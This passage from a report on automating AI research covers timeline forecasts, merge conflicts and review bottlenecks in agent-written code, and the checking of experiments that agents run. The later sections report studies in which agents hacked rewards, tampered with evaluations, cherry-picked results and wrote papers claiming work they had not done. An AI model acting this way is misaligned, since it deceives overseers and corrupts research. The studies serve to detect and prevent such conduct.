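These forecasts can change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier, but METR's assessment then brought those dates forward sharply.

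Other forecasters also revised their forecasts. In the spring, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* said that existing trends would probably lead to an intelligence explosion in 3 to 4 years, or in 1 to 2 with an acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that by November, Todd thought Anthropic's research could plausibly be nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, now expects it by 2030.

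Earlier panels may have been too cautious. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median among people with strong forecasting records was 8%. Fifteen months later, one leading company had probably doubled its pace.

### Where the critics disagree

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects an assumption behind the short forecasts, that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Extra compute for experiments may have contributed about as much as AI did. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling that compute alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. If AI has contributed less than the forecasts assume, there is less reason to extrapolate its effect.

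Tadepalli also tests the reported uplift by asking what people would give up to keep it. In the same formula, a company whose researchers work seven times faster thanks to AI would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was about 30% of their team's compute, which implies an uplift of only 1.3. But OpenAI's question compared current models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 is a gain on top of whatever GPT-5.2 already provided. It is still hard to reconcile with an uplift of 7 or 12, unless Anthropic's researchers get far more from AI than OpenAI's do.

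Google DeepMind's recent models are another reason to doubt that the acceleration will compound. Tadepalli argues that the company's public models have largely caught up with those of its rivals, even though its internal models were probably weaker. If better internal models already gave a decisive advantage, the companies that had them should have pulled further ahead.

The other assumption is that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. METR's assessment contains no evidence on this. Running code gives a result within minutes, but a drug trial or a business strategy may take years to produce one, and models need data from such work to get better at it. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in "narrow" abilities, the kind that improve algorithms and are easy to check, than across all economically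 useful work.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research judgement into two skills. One is picking small experiments whose results will hold at scale, which gives quick feedback. The other is knowing whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is hard to test. If both improve at the speed the AI Futures Project assumes for research judgement, the forecast date for AI overtaking top experts at virtually everything is June 2027. If the second improves one sixth as fast, the date is February 2029. Nobody has measured either speed well, though agents' poor results on open-ended research favour the slower assumption.

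Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed but thinks what follows "could still go either way". Davidson and the AI Futures Project differ mainly about compute. A strong compute bottleneck would not change Davidson's forecast of early automation, but it would prevent the explosion afterwards.

### Company targets and slower forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only months after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman one. The two milestones may not be equivalent, because if OpenAI defines "researcher" as loosely as it defined "research intern", it could meet its target with a system that no company would choose over its best staff. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of a more demanding milestone, an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously, being reached by the end of 2028.

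Anthropic does not commit itself to a date. Its report from June describes three futures:

- Progress stalls, because good research judgement doesn't come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving.
- AI does most of the development, while people choose directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is where things are probably heading.
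- AI builds its own successors, and the availability of compute largely sets the pace.

The second and third futures differ in whether models acquire research judgement. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if they never did, because each person would steer far more work. This is true only while the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If setting directions took 5% of the original time and people kept doing it at their present speed, Amdahl's law would cap the speedup at 20 times. That would be a very large gain, but better models could not take the company beyond it.

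In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects, because institutions have to change before they can make full use of it. A company could therefore automate its research in 2027 without proving them wrong. They disagree with Patel about whether a burst of progress inside AI companies would soon produce expert-level AI in every field.

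In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests a question for testing views like these: if AI took over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in one calendar year? People who agree about when such AI will arrive can give very different answers, depending on how much they think laboratories, factories and regulators would slow progress.

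The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, it asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

This is a much broader milestone than automating AI research, which explains part of the gap with the forecasts for 2027, but not all of it. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat *top* experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding. The panel answered before METR's assessment came out, and some members would probably give earlier dates now, but one report about one company could not close a two-decade gap. The gap reflects the assumption Tadepalli singles out,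 that mastery of AI research would quickly carry over to work where feedback is slow and data are scarce.

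## Merging and reviewing code written by agents

Code that an agent writes helps research only once a company adds it to the software it runs. Automated tests check each proposed change (a pull request), a reviewer reads it, a program such as Git merges it into the shared codebase, and the company deploys the result. Engineers designed these steps for the pace at which people write code. By spring 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, and writing code is no longer the slow part there.

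Suppose an agent at an AI company speeds up a shared function that reads stored examples for training and evaluation programs. The old function always returned the examples in the same order, but the agent's version returns each one as soon as it is ready. The change is 40 lines long and passes every test.

### When two changes clash

While that change waits for review, other agents are editing the same codebase, and any two open changes may clash. With *n* changes open at once, the number of pairs is

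$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If any two changes have a 1% chance of clashing, five changes (10 pairs) have about a 10% chance of at least one clash. Fifty changes (1,225 pairs) produce about 12 clashes on average, and about 39% of the changes clash with at least one other.

Waiting makes this worse. If *m* changes arrive each day and each stays open for *w* days, a new change meets about *mw* others. With a clash probability of *p*, the number of new clashes per day is about

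$$p\,m^2\,w$$

Doubling the number of changes quadruples the number of clashes, and halving the wait halves it. Emma Tang, who runs a data infrastructure team at OpenAI, told the technology publication Every in July 2026 that the team's number of pull requests had grown five- to tenfold in a year. If *p* and *w* had stayed the same, clashes would have grown 25- to 100-fold. The true increase was probably smaller, because many of the new changes add separate tools that few other changes touch.

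Git detects a conflict only when two changes edit the same lines. It compares both versions with their last common ancestor and, if it finds such an overlap, stops until someone decides what the result should be. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes these textual conflicts from build conflicts and semantic conflicts. In a build conflict, the changes merge cleanly but the combined program won't compile, for instance because one change makes a function require an extra input and the other calls the function in the old way. In a semantic conflict, the combined program runs but does the wrong thing.

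The faster reading function could easily cause a semantic conflict. Suppose that on the same day, another agent adds an evaluation that relies on the old fixed order to match a model's answers to an answer key by position. The two changes edit different files, and each passes its tests. Once both have merged, the evaluation marks correct answers as wrong. No error message appears, and researchers may conclude that their new model is worse than the last one.

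A merge queue catches some of these problems by testing each change together with all the changes ahead of it. A common sign that a team needs one is that the shared codebase keeps failing its tests even though every change passed separately. The queue uses computing time and delays merges. If the tests take 30 minutes, a queue that handles one change at a time can merge at most 48 a day. Batches of five raise the limit to 240, but when a batch fails, the system has to split it and test again to find the change that caused the failure. If 2% of changes fail, about 10% of batches of five will fail, and 33% of batches of 20.

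The queue would still let the broken evaluation through unless one of its tests ran that evaluation on a model with a known score. An interface contract would have caught the problem earlier, when the first agent submitted its change. The contract is a written guarantee about how shared code behaves, such as "returns examples in their stored order", backed by a test that fails if anyone breaks it. But somebody has to work out which behaviour other programs rely on, and each guarantee makes the shared code harder to improve. Here, the contract would have blocked a real speedup until someone updated every program that needed the old order.

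### How often agents' changes conflict

Xu and colleagues measured textual conflicts in AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to GitHub projects. In the more popular projects, 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another pull request from an agent. The team took one such pair from each of several hundred projects and tried to merge the two changes. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

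If each pair of open changes has a 19.8% chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs, five open changes would produce at least one conflict 89% of the time. A large company's codebase should have a lower rate, since its changes are spread over many more files. The higher rate for pairs from different products may have little to do with the products, since only 122 projects had such pairs and those projects may differ from the rest in other ways.

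Many of the conflicts involved whole files, not just edits to the same lines. In about 27% of the conflict reports, one change edited a file that the other had deleted, and in another 15%, both changes created the same new file with different contents. This looks like a failure to divide up the work. A person who knows that a colleague is replacing a file will usually wait, but two agents that start from the same version of the code have no information about each other's changes unless someone provides it. Assigning each agent its own part of the codebase would help, but it would require more planning before the work starts.

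In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested agents' changes against the main version of each project instead of against one another. Of 107,026 pull requests, 27.67% conflicted. The sample contains only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, because Git keeps no record of conflicts resolved before a merge. The rate for all agent-written changes could therefore be quite different. Ogenrwot and Businge had no matching sample of human changes, but they cite a study from long before coding agents in which nearly 20% of merges across 2,731 Java projects needed manual work.

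The data support engineers' frequent advice to reduce conflicts by making changes smaller, but only for very small changes. Changes of about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for changes of 25 lines and 32–33% for changes of 46 to 185 lines. Splitting a 185-line change into four would leave each part almost as likely to conflict as the whole. A better reason to keep changes small is that people can review them quickly, so the changes stay open for less time.

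### The review queue

If a company's reviewers can handle 100 changes a day and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 400 after 20 working days. A new change then waits four days for review and could conflict with any of the 400 changes ahead of it. Even if each pair has only a 0.1% chance of conflicting, the new change has a 33% chance of conflicting with at least one of them. When it does, its author has to revise it and a reviewer may have to read it again, which makes the queue longer.

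Long queues can form even when reviewers have spare capacity, because changes arrive in bursts and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, a change spends an average of

$$\frac{1}{c-m}$$

days waiting and under review, where *c* is the number of changes reviewers can handle per day and *m* is the number that arrive. With a capacity of 100, this is a tenth of a day at 90 arrivals and a full day at 99. A manager should therefore watch how long changes wait. The number of completed reviews is a poor warning sign, because it stays at 100 a day however long the queue becomes.

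Review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as the volume of code grew, though the company's account gives no waiting times. The same pressure built up on the small OpenAI team behind an internal data analysis agent that more than 5,000 employees use, according to Every. Eight months before the article, people who wanted a change to the agent asked the team to make it. Two months later, they were asking whether they could write it themselves. By the spring, they were sending in finished code from Codex and asking for a review. The team no longer had to write those changes, but it had to understand code that Codex had written at other people's request.

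Agents can also make each review longer by giving reviewers more code to read. According to *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, agents commonly write two to three times as much code as a task needs. This is one developer's experience and may not hold more widely.

The OpenAI team responded by writing shared instructions that have Codex test, document and refine a change before the team sees it. A separate Codex bot then reviews the change and often catches things the first agent missed. For large or risky changes, the team has further agents investigate particular concerns, such as whether the new code could disrupt another system. The largest changes may get more than a dozen of these agents. People still look at every pull request, so reviewers' time still limits how much the team can merge.

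A company could go further and let low-risk changes skip human review. If a fifth of the 120 daily changes skipped review, reviewers would receive 96 a day and the backlog would stop growing. But the company could mistake a risky change for a low-risk one. The faster reading function, for example, would look low-risk because it is only 40 lines long and passes every test.

### What an automated reviewer misses

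At Anthropic, Claude now checks every proposed code change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before the change can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. Those bugs had all passed the checks in use at the time, so catching a third of them is a good result.

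Incidents could still rise with a reviewer that stops a third of dangerous bugs. If the number of dangerous bugs grows in proportion to the amount of code, eight times as much code brings eight times as many bugs, and the reviewer would let through 5.3 times as many as before. It would have to stop seven out of eight to keep incidents level.

The analysis also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches three of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes. Engineers then get about 53 warnings, of which three are real. They may well start ignoring warnings, especially when other work is waiting. If engineers dismiss most warnings without changing any code, either the reviewer raises too many false alarms or the engineers have stopped reading the warnings, and a team needs to find out which.

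Anthropic does not describe the two thirds of bugs that the reviewer missed. Some bugs are hard for any reviewer to find by reading a proposed change. The code may depend on another change that merges later, or fail only when millions of people use the service at once. It may also match the written request but not what the requester wanted.

Venkat Venkataramani, who runs applied infrastructure engineering at OpenAI, told Every that simply expanding the testing and deployment systems would only let more bad code through. Venkataramani proposed a series of filters, each checking for different problems, and said that adding 10 of them would eventually produce clean code.

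If ten filters each catch a third of bugs and fail independently, (2/3)^10^ of bugs, or 1.7%, get through, which would offset a nearly 60-fold rise in the volume of code. But if a fifth of bugs can't be caught by any of the ten, at least 20% get through, and the filters offset no more than a fivefold rise. Several copies of one model are likely to miss the same bugs, so the tenth copy may catch very few that the others missed.

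When an agent writes both the code and its tests, it can misunderstand a request and write a test for its own misunderstanding, which the code will then pass. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and the configuration that runs them. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The product has daily users inside the company, so the method can produce working software.

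A change that edits existing tests along with the code they check is a warning sign. One remedy is to have someone else write the tests from the original request, which takes time and requires a request clear enough to test. Tang wants the team that owns each system to supply a review agent that would check changes against the team's knowledge of what tends to break. *VeeReview* (2026) classifies whether agents' changes come with evidence of testing that matches what they build. For example, a change to how two services communicate needs a test that runs both services.

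### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge, as METR has found with agents' changes. It may duplicate something the project already has, ignore the project's conventions or be too convoluted to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, therefore grades agents on whether a project's maintainers would accept their changes.

GitHub provides evidence from real decisions, though the results vary widely:

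| Study | Changes covered | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) | Written with Claude Code | 16.2%, against 9.0% for human-written changes |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) | From five agents, in projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks) | 38.7% |
| *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) | Bug fixes from four agents, without Codex | 46.4% |

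Only the first row includes a comparison with people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) compared agent-written changes with human-written ones from the same developers and projects, so differences between developers cannot easily explain the gap. Most changes in both groups merged without revision, and agent-written changes did not need significantly more revision. The other two rates are much higher, but they cover different agents, projects and kinds of work, and human-written fixes in those projects might also have high rejection rates.

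A good change can still be rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which researchers read rejected agent pull requests one by one. The most common reasons for rejection were that reviewers had abandoned the pull request, that it duplicated other work, or that it failed to build or pass tests. Abandoned pull requests partly reflect reviewers' lack of time. Duplicates show that nobody checked whether the work was needed, and they waste reviewers' time even when the code is perfect.

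These studies mostly cover agents from 2025, and today's agents write better code. The conflict rates may have changed less than the rejection rates, because two good changes can still edit the same lines. Neither kind of study measures how many merged changes developers later reversed. A company can track the share of agent-written and human-written changes it reverses within, say, 30 days. Without that number, a high acceptance rate could mean either good code or careless review.

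### Quality over many changes

A codebase can get worse even when each change is acceptable, and a benchmark with only one task per codebase would miss this decline. *Slop Code Bench* tests for it by having agents carry out up to eight successive tasks on each of 20 codebases. In Vector Engineering Lab's account of the results, also titled *Slop Code Bench*, results worsened on every measure as the tasks went on, including the code's structure and length, the share of tests it passed and the cost of the work. Instructions to avoid sloppy code, or to plan first, improved the code at the start.

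Companies' own accounts of code quality are mixed. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but had roughly caught up by May 2026, though not everyone there agrees. The company expected it to be better than human code within the year. OpenAI's researchers, however, complained of "AI slop" in November, though the phrase can cover bad writing and bad ideas as well as bad code. Both views may be accurate, since an agent can write clean functions and still add far more of them than a project needs.

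Regular clean-up can slow the decline, and agents can do much of it. But someone must review each clean-up, and because clean-ups often touch many files, they are especially likely to conflict with other work. A team can tell it is falling behind if similar requests take agents longer, or use more tokens, than they did a few months earlier.

### Code that nobody owns

Even good code needs someone who understands it when it breaks. Tang's team receives some of its code from colleagues in non-technical jobs, who submit programs built with Flink, a system for analysing continuous data streams, without knowing Flink. When such a program fails, its author often cannot help, and Tang told Every that "nobody owns it anymore except us."

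Professional engineers can lose track of how their code works too. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months, and another described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why". These are individual comments. Engineers have always had to maintain code that other people wrote, but the original author could usually explain it. A person who only approved an agent's change may never have understood it.

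Agents also replace some of the conversations through which colleagues learned about each other's work. An Anthropic employee said that small favours, such as help getting a script to run, used to create "a little mutual awareness". Asking colleagues for help less often saves time, as the decline in OpenAI's office hours suggests, but it also means that fewer people know how a neighbouring team's system works. Teams may not notice this until an incident involves both systems.

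The usual remedy is to require a named owner for every program before it goes into production. The owner must be able to explain what the program does, respond when it fails and switch it off when nobody needs it. This would slow down the employee Tang describes, who can now build a working prototype over a weekend. It would also show which prototypes nobody cares enough to maintain. Companies can test whether owners understand their programs by asking them to diagnose a simulated failure without an agent, though this takes hours away from other work.

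Venkataramani expects engineers to move from reviewing code to reviewing the instructions given to agents, and later the plans behind those instructions. This would relieve the review bottleneck, since a page of instructions is much quicker to read than thousands of lines of code. But it would also remove the code review in which a person could have noticed that the new reading function no longer kept its examples in order. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to the instruction, which was only to make the function faster.

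### After deployment

Companies need to know how often deployed changes cause failures and how quickly they can recover. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, uses measures such as the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that cause a problem needing a fix. Teams should also track the number of failures per engineer, because it can grow even when the failure rate stays the same. A team that deploys 10 changes a day with a 5% failure rate has one failure every two days. At 80 changes a day and the same rate, it has four failures a day, probably with the same number of people to handle them.

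Reports of trouble were already common in the spring. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reported more outages, quality problems and sloppy software as engineers used agents daily, and even slower delivery. Uber had built close to a dozen internal systems to deal with agents' code, which gives some idea of how much work the remedies take. At OpenAI, Tang's team saw more delays in data processing and more dashboards that failed to load. Venkataramani expects that a year's worth of incidents at the present rate could soon occur in a single week.

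Every's article does not trace any of these failures to a particular change, so it is hard to say how much agents' mistakes contributed. More programs also put more load on shared systems, which can fail under that load even if all the code is correct. In one of Tang's examples, an app refreshes every few seconds although its data changes only once a day. At one refresh every five seconds, each open copy sends 17,280 requests a day to collect one update. A post-mortem (a written analysis of an incident) would separate these causes if it recorded who or what wrote the change, which checks it passed, whether a person had read it and whether load contributed.

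Merging more changes has only a small effect on the number of tests needed to find a faulty one. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, a team that merges 10 changes a day has 30 changes to search, and one that merges 80 has 240. If each team tests the version halfway through its list and keeps halving what remains, the first needs about five tests and the second about eight.

Removing the faulty change is harder, because later work may depend on it. OpenAI had this problem in October 2026 with a set of mathematics results from an internal model. According to The Rundown AI, the day after releasing them it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it, and it revised 14 others. In a codebase, agents can build a great deal on a faulty function within three days. Companies limit the damage by releasing a change to a small share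 of machines or users first and reversing it automatically if errors rise. This delays every good change too, and it works only for faults that produce visible errors, so it doesn't catch a wrong evaluation score.

Some of the strain falls on shared services such as GitHub. According to Anthropic, GitHub's chief operating officer said it was "pushing incredibly hard" on capacity to keep up with the surge in commits. A GitHub outage can stop thousands of teams from merging code. Slow downloads and longer waits for automated tests to start are early signs of trouble. A company can keep a copy of its code elsewhere and run its own testing machines, but it then has to pay for and maintain both.

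A successful agent tool can quickly overload an internal service. An OpenAI team gave Codex a way to fetch data from an internal export system, so that colleagues no longer had to write database queries. Within about two weeks, this experiment accounted for more than half of the system's use. The team then had to handle unusual requests and document previously undocumented parts of the system, which took time away from other maintenance. Usage limits would have spread out the work, but they would also have turned away colleagues who found the tool useful.

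### Agents that repair the system

Agents are also some of the best tools for dealing with these failures. One night at OpenAI, a researcher's agent hit a failed data export while the researcher and the on-call engineer were asleep. The agent posted a message about the failure, investigated it, tried other approaches when it got stuck and had the data ready by morning. After a repair, Molly O'Connor, an engineer on the data platform team, now often adds to Codex's shared instructions so that it can fix similar problems in future.

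Anthropic gives larger examples, in which Claude diagnosed the crashing training jobs in two hours and made 800 fixes for one class of errors. The company says people are slow to fix other people's bugs because it is hard to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind at once. Agent-written code is difficult for people to maintain for the same reason, so agents may partly make up for the loss of understanding they cause.

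Reviewers can easily check whether a repair has worked, because a job stops crashing or errors fall, but it is much harder to check whether a new feature belongs in the codebase or will still make sense in a year. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar limit in a field report by OpenAI and academic partners. Agents updated and sped up ageing scientific programs, but much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

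Repairs also have to go through review. If each of Claude's 800 fixes had been a separate pull request, a team that can review 100 changes a day would have spent eight days reviewing nothing else. Security work has run into the same limit. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding such flaws to patching them quickly enough.

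## Checking experiments that agents run and analyse

An experiment can run without errors and still lead a team to the wrong conclusion. Agents make this more likely because they let teams run many more experiments. A team that once tried five changes to its training recipe in a month and now tries a hundred will find more changes that work, but also many more that only seem to work. If the team uses one of those in a large training run, the model may turn out worse, and staff may need weeks to work out why.

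### Picking the best of many results

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes, none of which has any effect. The scores will still differ, because each training run starts from random weights and reads its examples in a random order. If the scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the 100 changes will appear to gain about 1.25 points. In general, with *N* worthless changes and normally distributed errors of size σ, the best one appears to gain

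$$m_N\,\sigma, \qquad m_{10} = 1.54,\quad m_{100} = 2.51,\quad m_{1000} = 3.24$$

Repeat runs shrink this false gain, and the extra compute they take depends on which changes the team repeats. The figures below apply if the team has measured the unchanged recipe often enough to ignore the error in that measurement.

| Procedure | Training runs | Apparent gain of the best worthless change |
|---|---|---|
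| Run each change once | 100 | 1.25 points |
| Run each change four times | 400 | 0.63 |
| Run each once, then run the top ten 16 more times each | 260 | 0.19 |
| Run each once, then run the winner 16 more times | 116 | 0 on average |

The last two procedures work only if the team discards the first-round scores, which were high partly by luck. Retesting only the winner takes the least compute, but it usually misses real improvements. If one of the hundred changes truly adds half a point, it gets the top score in the first round only about 8% of the time and reaches the top ten a little under 40% of the time. A change that adds a full point reaches the top ten about three quarters of the time.

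Comparing two versions that are both promising takes more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each version. With σ at 0.5, that is 16 runs for a half-point difference and 64 for a quarter of a point. Real comparisons can be just as expensive. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates that detecting one model upgrade on its task takes about 21 runs of each model. Telling apart the agents it compared on a single model takes 39 to 113.

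Repeat runs can't remove luck that comes from the test itself, because a change that happens to suit the 500 questions in a benchmark will suit them every time. A held-out test addresses this by using data that played no part in choosing the change. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the gains that agents achieved on one year's data shrank by two thirds on a later year's. A held-out test needs little compute, since the models already exist, but it becomes a slightly weaker check each time a team uses the result to choose between versions, because the choice then depends partly on luck in that test too.

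Agents can also create a false gain by choosing when to stop an experiment. If an agent checks its results after each of ten equal batches of runs, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, it will wrongly conclude that a worthless change helps 19% of the time. A team can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance, or by requiring significance at about the 1% level at each of the ten checks. Small real gains take more runs to confirm at the stricter level. Stopping early because a change looks hopeless doesn't create false gains, and saves compute.

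Agents have made these mistakes in practice. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Owen and Bye gave agents a complete research project, the agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their working notes showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after correction. *Athanor* (2026), which describes a system of agents that research the later stages of training, also finds that single evaluations give higher scores than averages over several random starting points.

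### High scores for the wrong reason

A gain can appear in every repeat run and still not be the improvement the team wanted. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists ways to exploit the graders of existing research tasks. One task is to teach an image classifier new classes without making it forget old ones. An agent can freeze a ready-made model and sort images by their similarity to the average image of each class. The model avoids forgetting only because its training has stopped, but it ties with a published method because the metric measures only accuracy. In another task, a simulated robot gets about 1,000 points per attempt from a bonus for staying upright, whether or not it learns to move.

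How often agents take such shortcuts depends on how much of the experiment they control. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks. The instructions told the models to reach a pass mark and neither encouraged nor forbade exploits. The models exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but in only 2.9% of attempts at tasks that asked for a specific program. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself. In another, models trained on the test labels.

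When the researchers could date the first sign of an exploit, it came a median of 71% of the way through the session, so someone who watches only the start of a run will miss most exploits. Each session lasted at most an hour, and an agent short of time may be more likely to cheat than one with days to work.

Some shortcuts are in the data, so checking the evaluation code won't find them. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. In one task, the agent must predict a number for each record, and many records share a source, such as a user or device. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can look up a source's past values instead of learning the general pattern. That shortcut fails on a hidden test made up of new sources.

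Across seven agents and three kinds of task, judges concluded in 57.1% of their verdicts on submissions that the agent had exploited a shortcut. Looking up values is arguably a fair response to an instruction to maximise the public score, and half the runs had no other instruction. In the other half, the prompt warned against leakage and shared sources, but the rate was only 6.2 points lower. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. The hidden test was far more effective. On the two tasks that involved predicting numbers, every submission that the judges called an exploit did worse on the hidden data, usually by a wide margin.

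A team therefore has to consider how the data a model receives in use will differ from its training data. A random split would have put the same users in both the training and test sets and hidden the problem. If a model will be used for new users, the held-out test set should contain only users who are not in the training data.

Agents can also interfere with the evaluation directly. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) distinguish tampering with the code that computes or reports a score from using held-out data in training, and their benchmark records file access and code changes to catch both. Prasad and colleagues report that Atinafu and Cohen found tampering in about half of the runs without a scripted attack. Keeping the scoring program on a machine the agent can't reach prevents the tampering but not the lookup trick. Huang and colleagues recommend that a separate system also recompute the result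 on data chosen to expose likely exploits. This takes little compute compared with training, but someone has to guess the exploits in advance.

### Auditing agents' papers and logs

An agent can misreport a real result. The 2025 benchmark MLR-Bench found invented or invalid results in about 80% of the coding agents' work it inspected. In the most thorough recent audit, *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, for 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. An AI judge then checked each agent-written paper against the agent's code and logs.

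Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check and none met all of the scientists' conditions. A paper could fail in several ways:

| Problem | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper did not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the evidence | 85 |
| The agent claimed work it had not done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

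A single broken condition was enough for a paper to fail the check, but 104 papers would have failed even if they had only needed to meet 90% of the conditions. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while six of the nine agents never passed.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two sizes, but its launch program included them at only one size. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, though four planned experiments had never started. Comparing the runs with a plan that the agent could not edit after the work began would have revealed the missing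 experiments.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 reported figures from the same papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report the accuracy of one version of a model as that of another. Searching the agent's files for each number accepted 87–95% of these misattributed figures.

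Their own program also checks whether the words around a figure match the label of the stored result. Of the 85 figures it certified, 78 were correctly attributed. It certified only about a quarter of all figures, and most of the rest were traceable, so a failed check is a reason to inspect a figure but isn't evidence of an error. It would be simpler to prevent the problem by inserting the paper's numbers directly from the result files.

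An audit can also cover the steps that led to a result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned the logs of 119 agent runs into graphs that link each statement to the experiments that tested it. An agent's statement counts only if the output of something it ran supports it. Only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real when checked against the logged results. In one run, the agent drew usable conclusions from 30 of the 62 experiments it launched.

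### From small models to large ones

A genuine, repeatable gain on a small model may still disappear on a large one. Small models often lack the capacity to learn everything in their training data, so a change that helps them learn common patterns sooner raises their scores. A large model would have learned those patterns anyway. The best-known recent example is the weak-supervision method that worked on small models but gave Claude Sonnet 4 no clear improvement.

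Teams test for this with a ladder of increasing model sizes. The loss of a well-tuned model usually follows a curve of the form

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* depend on the recipe. A change can lower *a*, which helps at every size, but also lower *b*, which makes the model benefit less from growth. Suppose the old recipe has *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 0.10, and the new one has *a* = 1.9 and *b* = 0.09:

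| Compute, in small runs | Old recipe, loss above *E* | New recipe, loss above *E* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.589 | 1.544 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 1.262 | 1.255 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.020 | −0.018 |

The new recipe wins the first three comparisons but would make the large model worse. The shrinking gain is the warning sign, and a team would miss it by checking only which recipe won at each size. Running both recipes once at the three smaller sizes takes as much compute as 222 small runs, about a fifth of the compute for the final run. The team may need to use more compute to repeat the runs at the third size, because ordinary variation between runs could hide a gain of 0.007.

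The comparison is fair only if the team tunes both recipes equally well at each size. Agents tend to put their effort into tuning the new recipe, and an old recipe with a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is easy to beat. A team that relies solely on a ladder will also miss methods that help only large models. A falling loss does not guarantee better performance on long tasks, so changes to reinforcement learning also need a ladder of task scores.

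### Calibrating a model that grades other models

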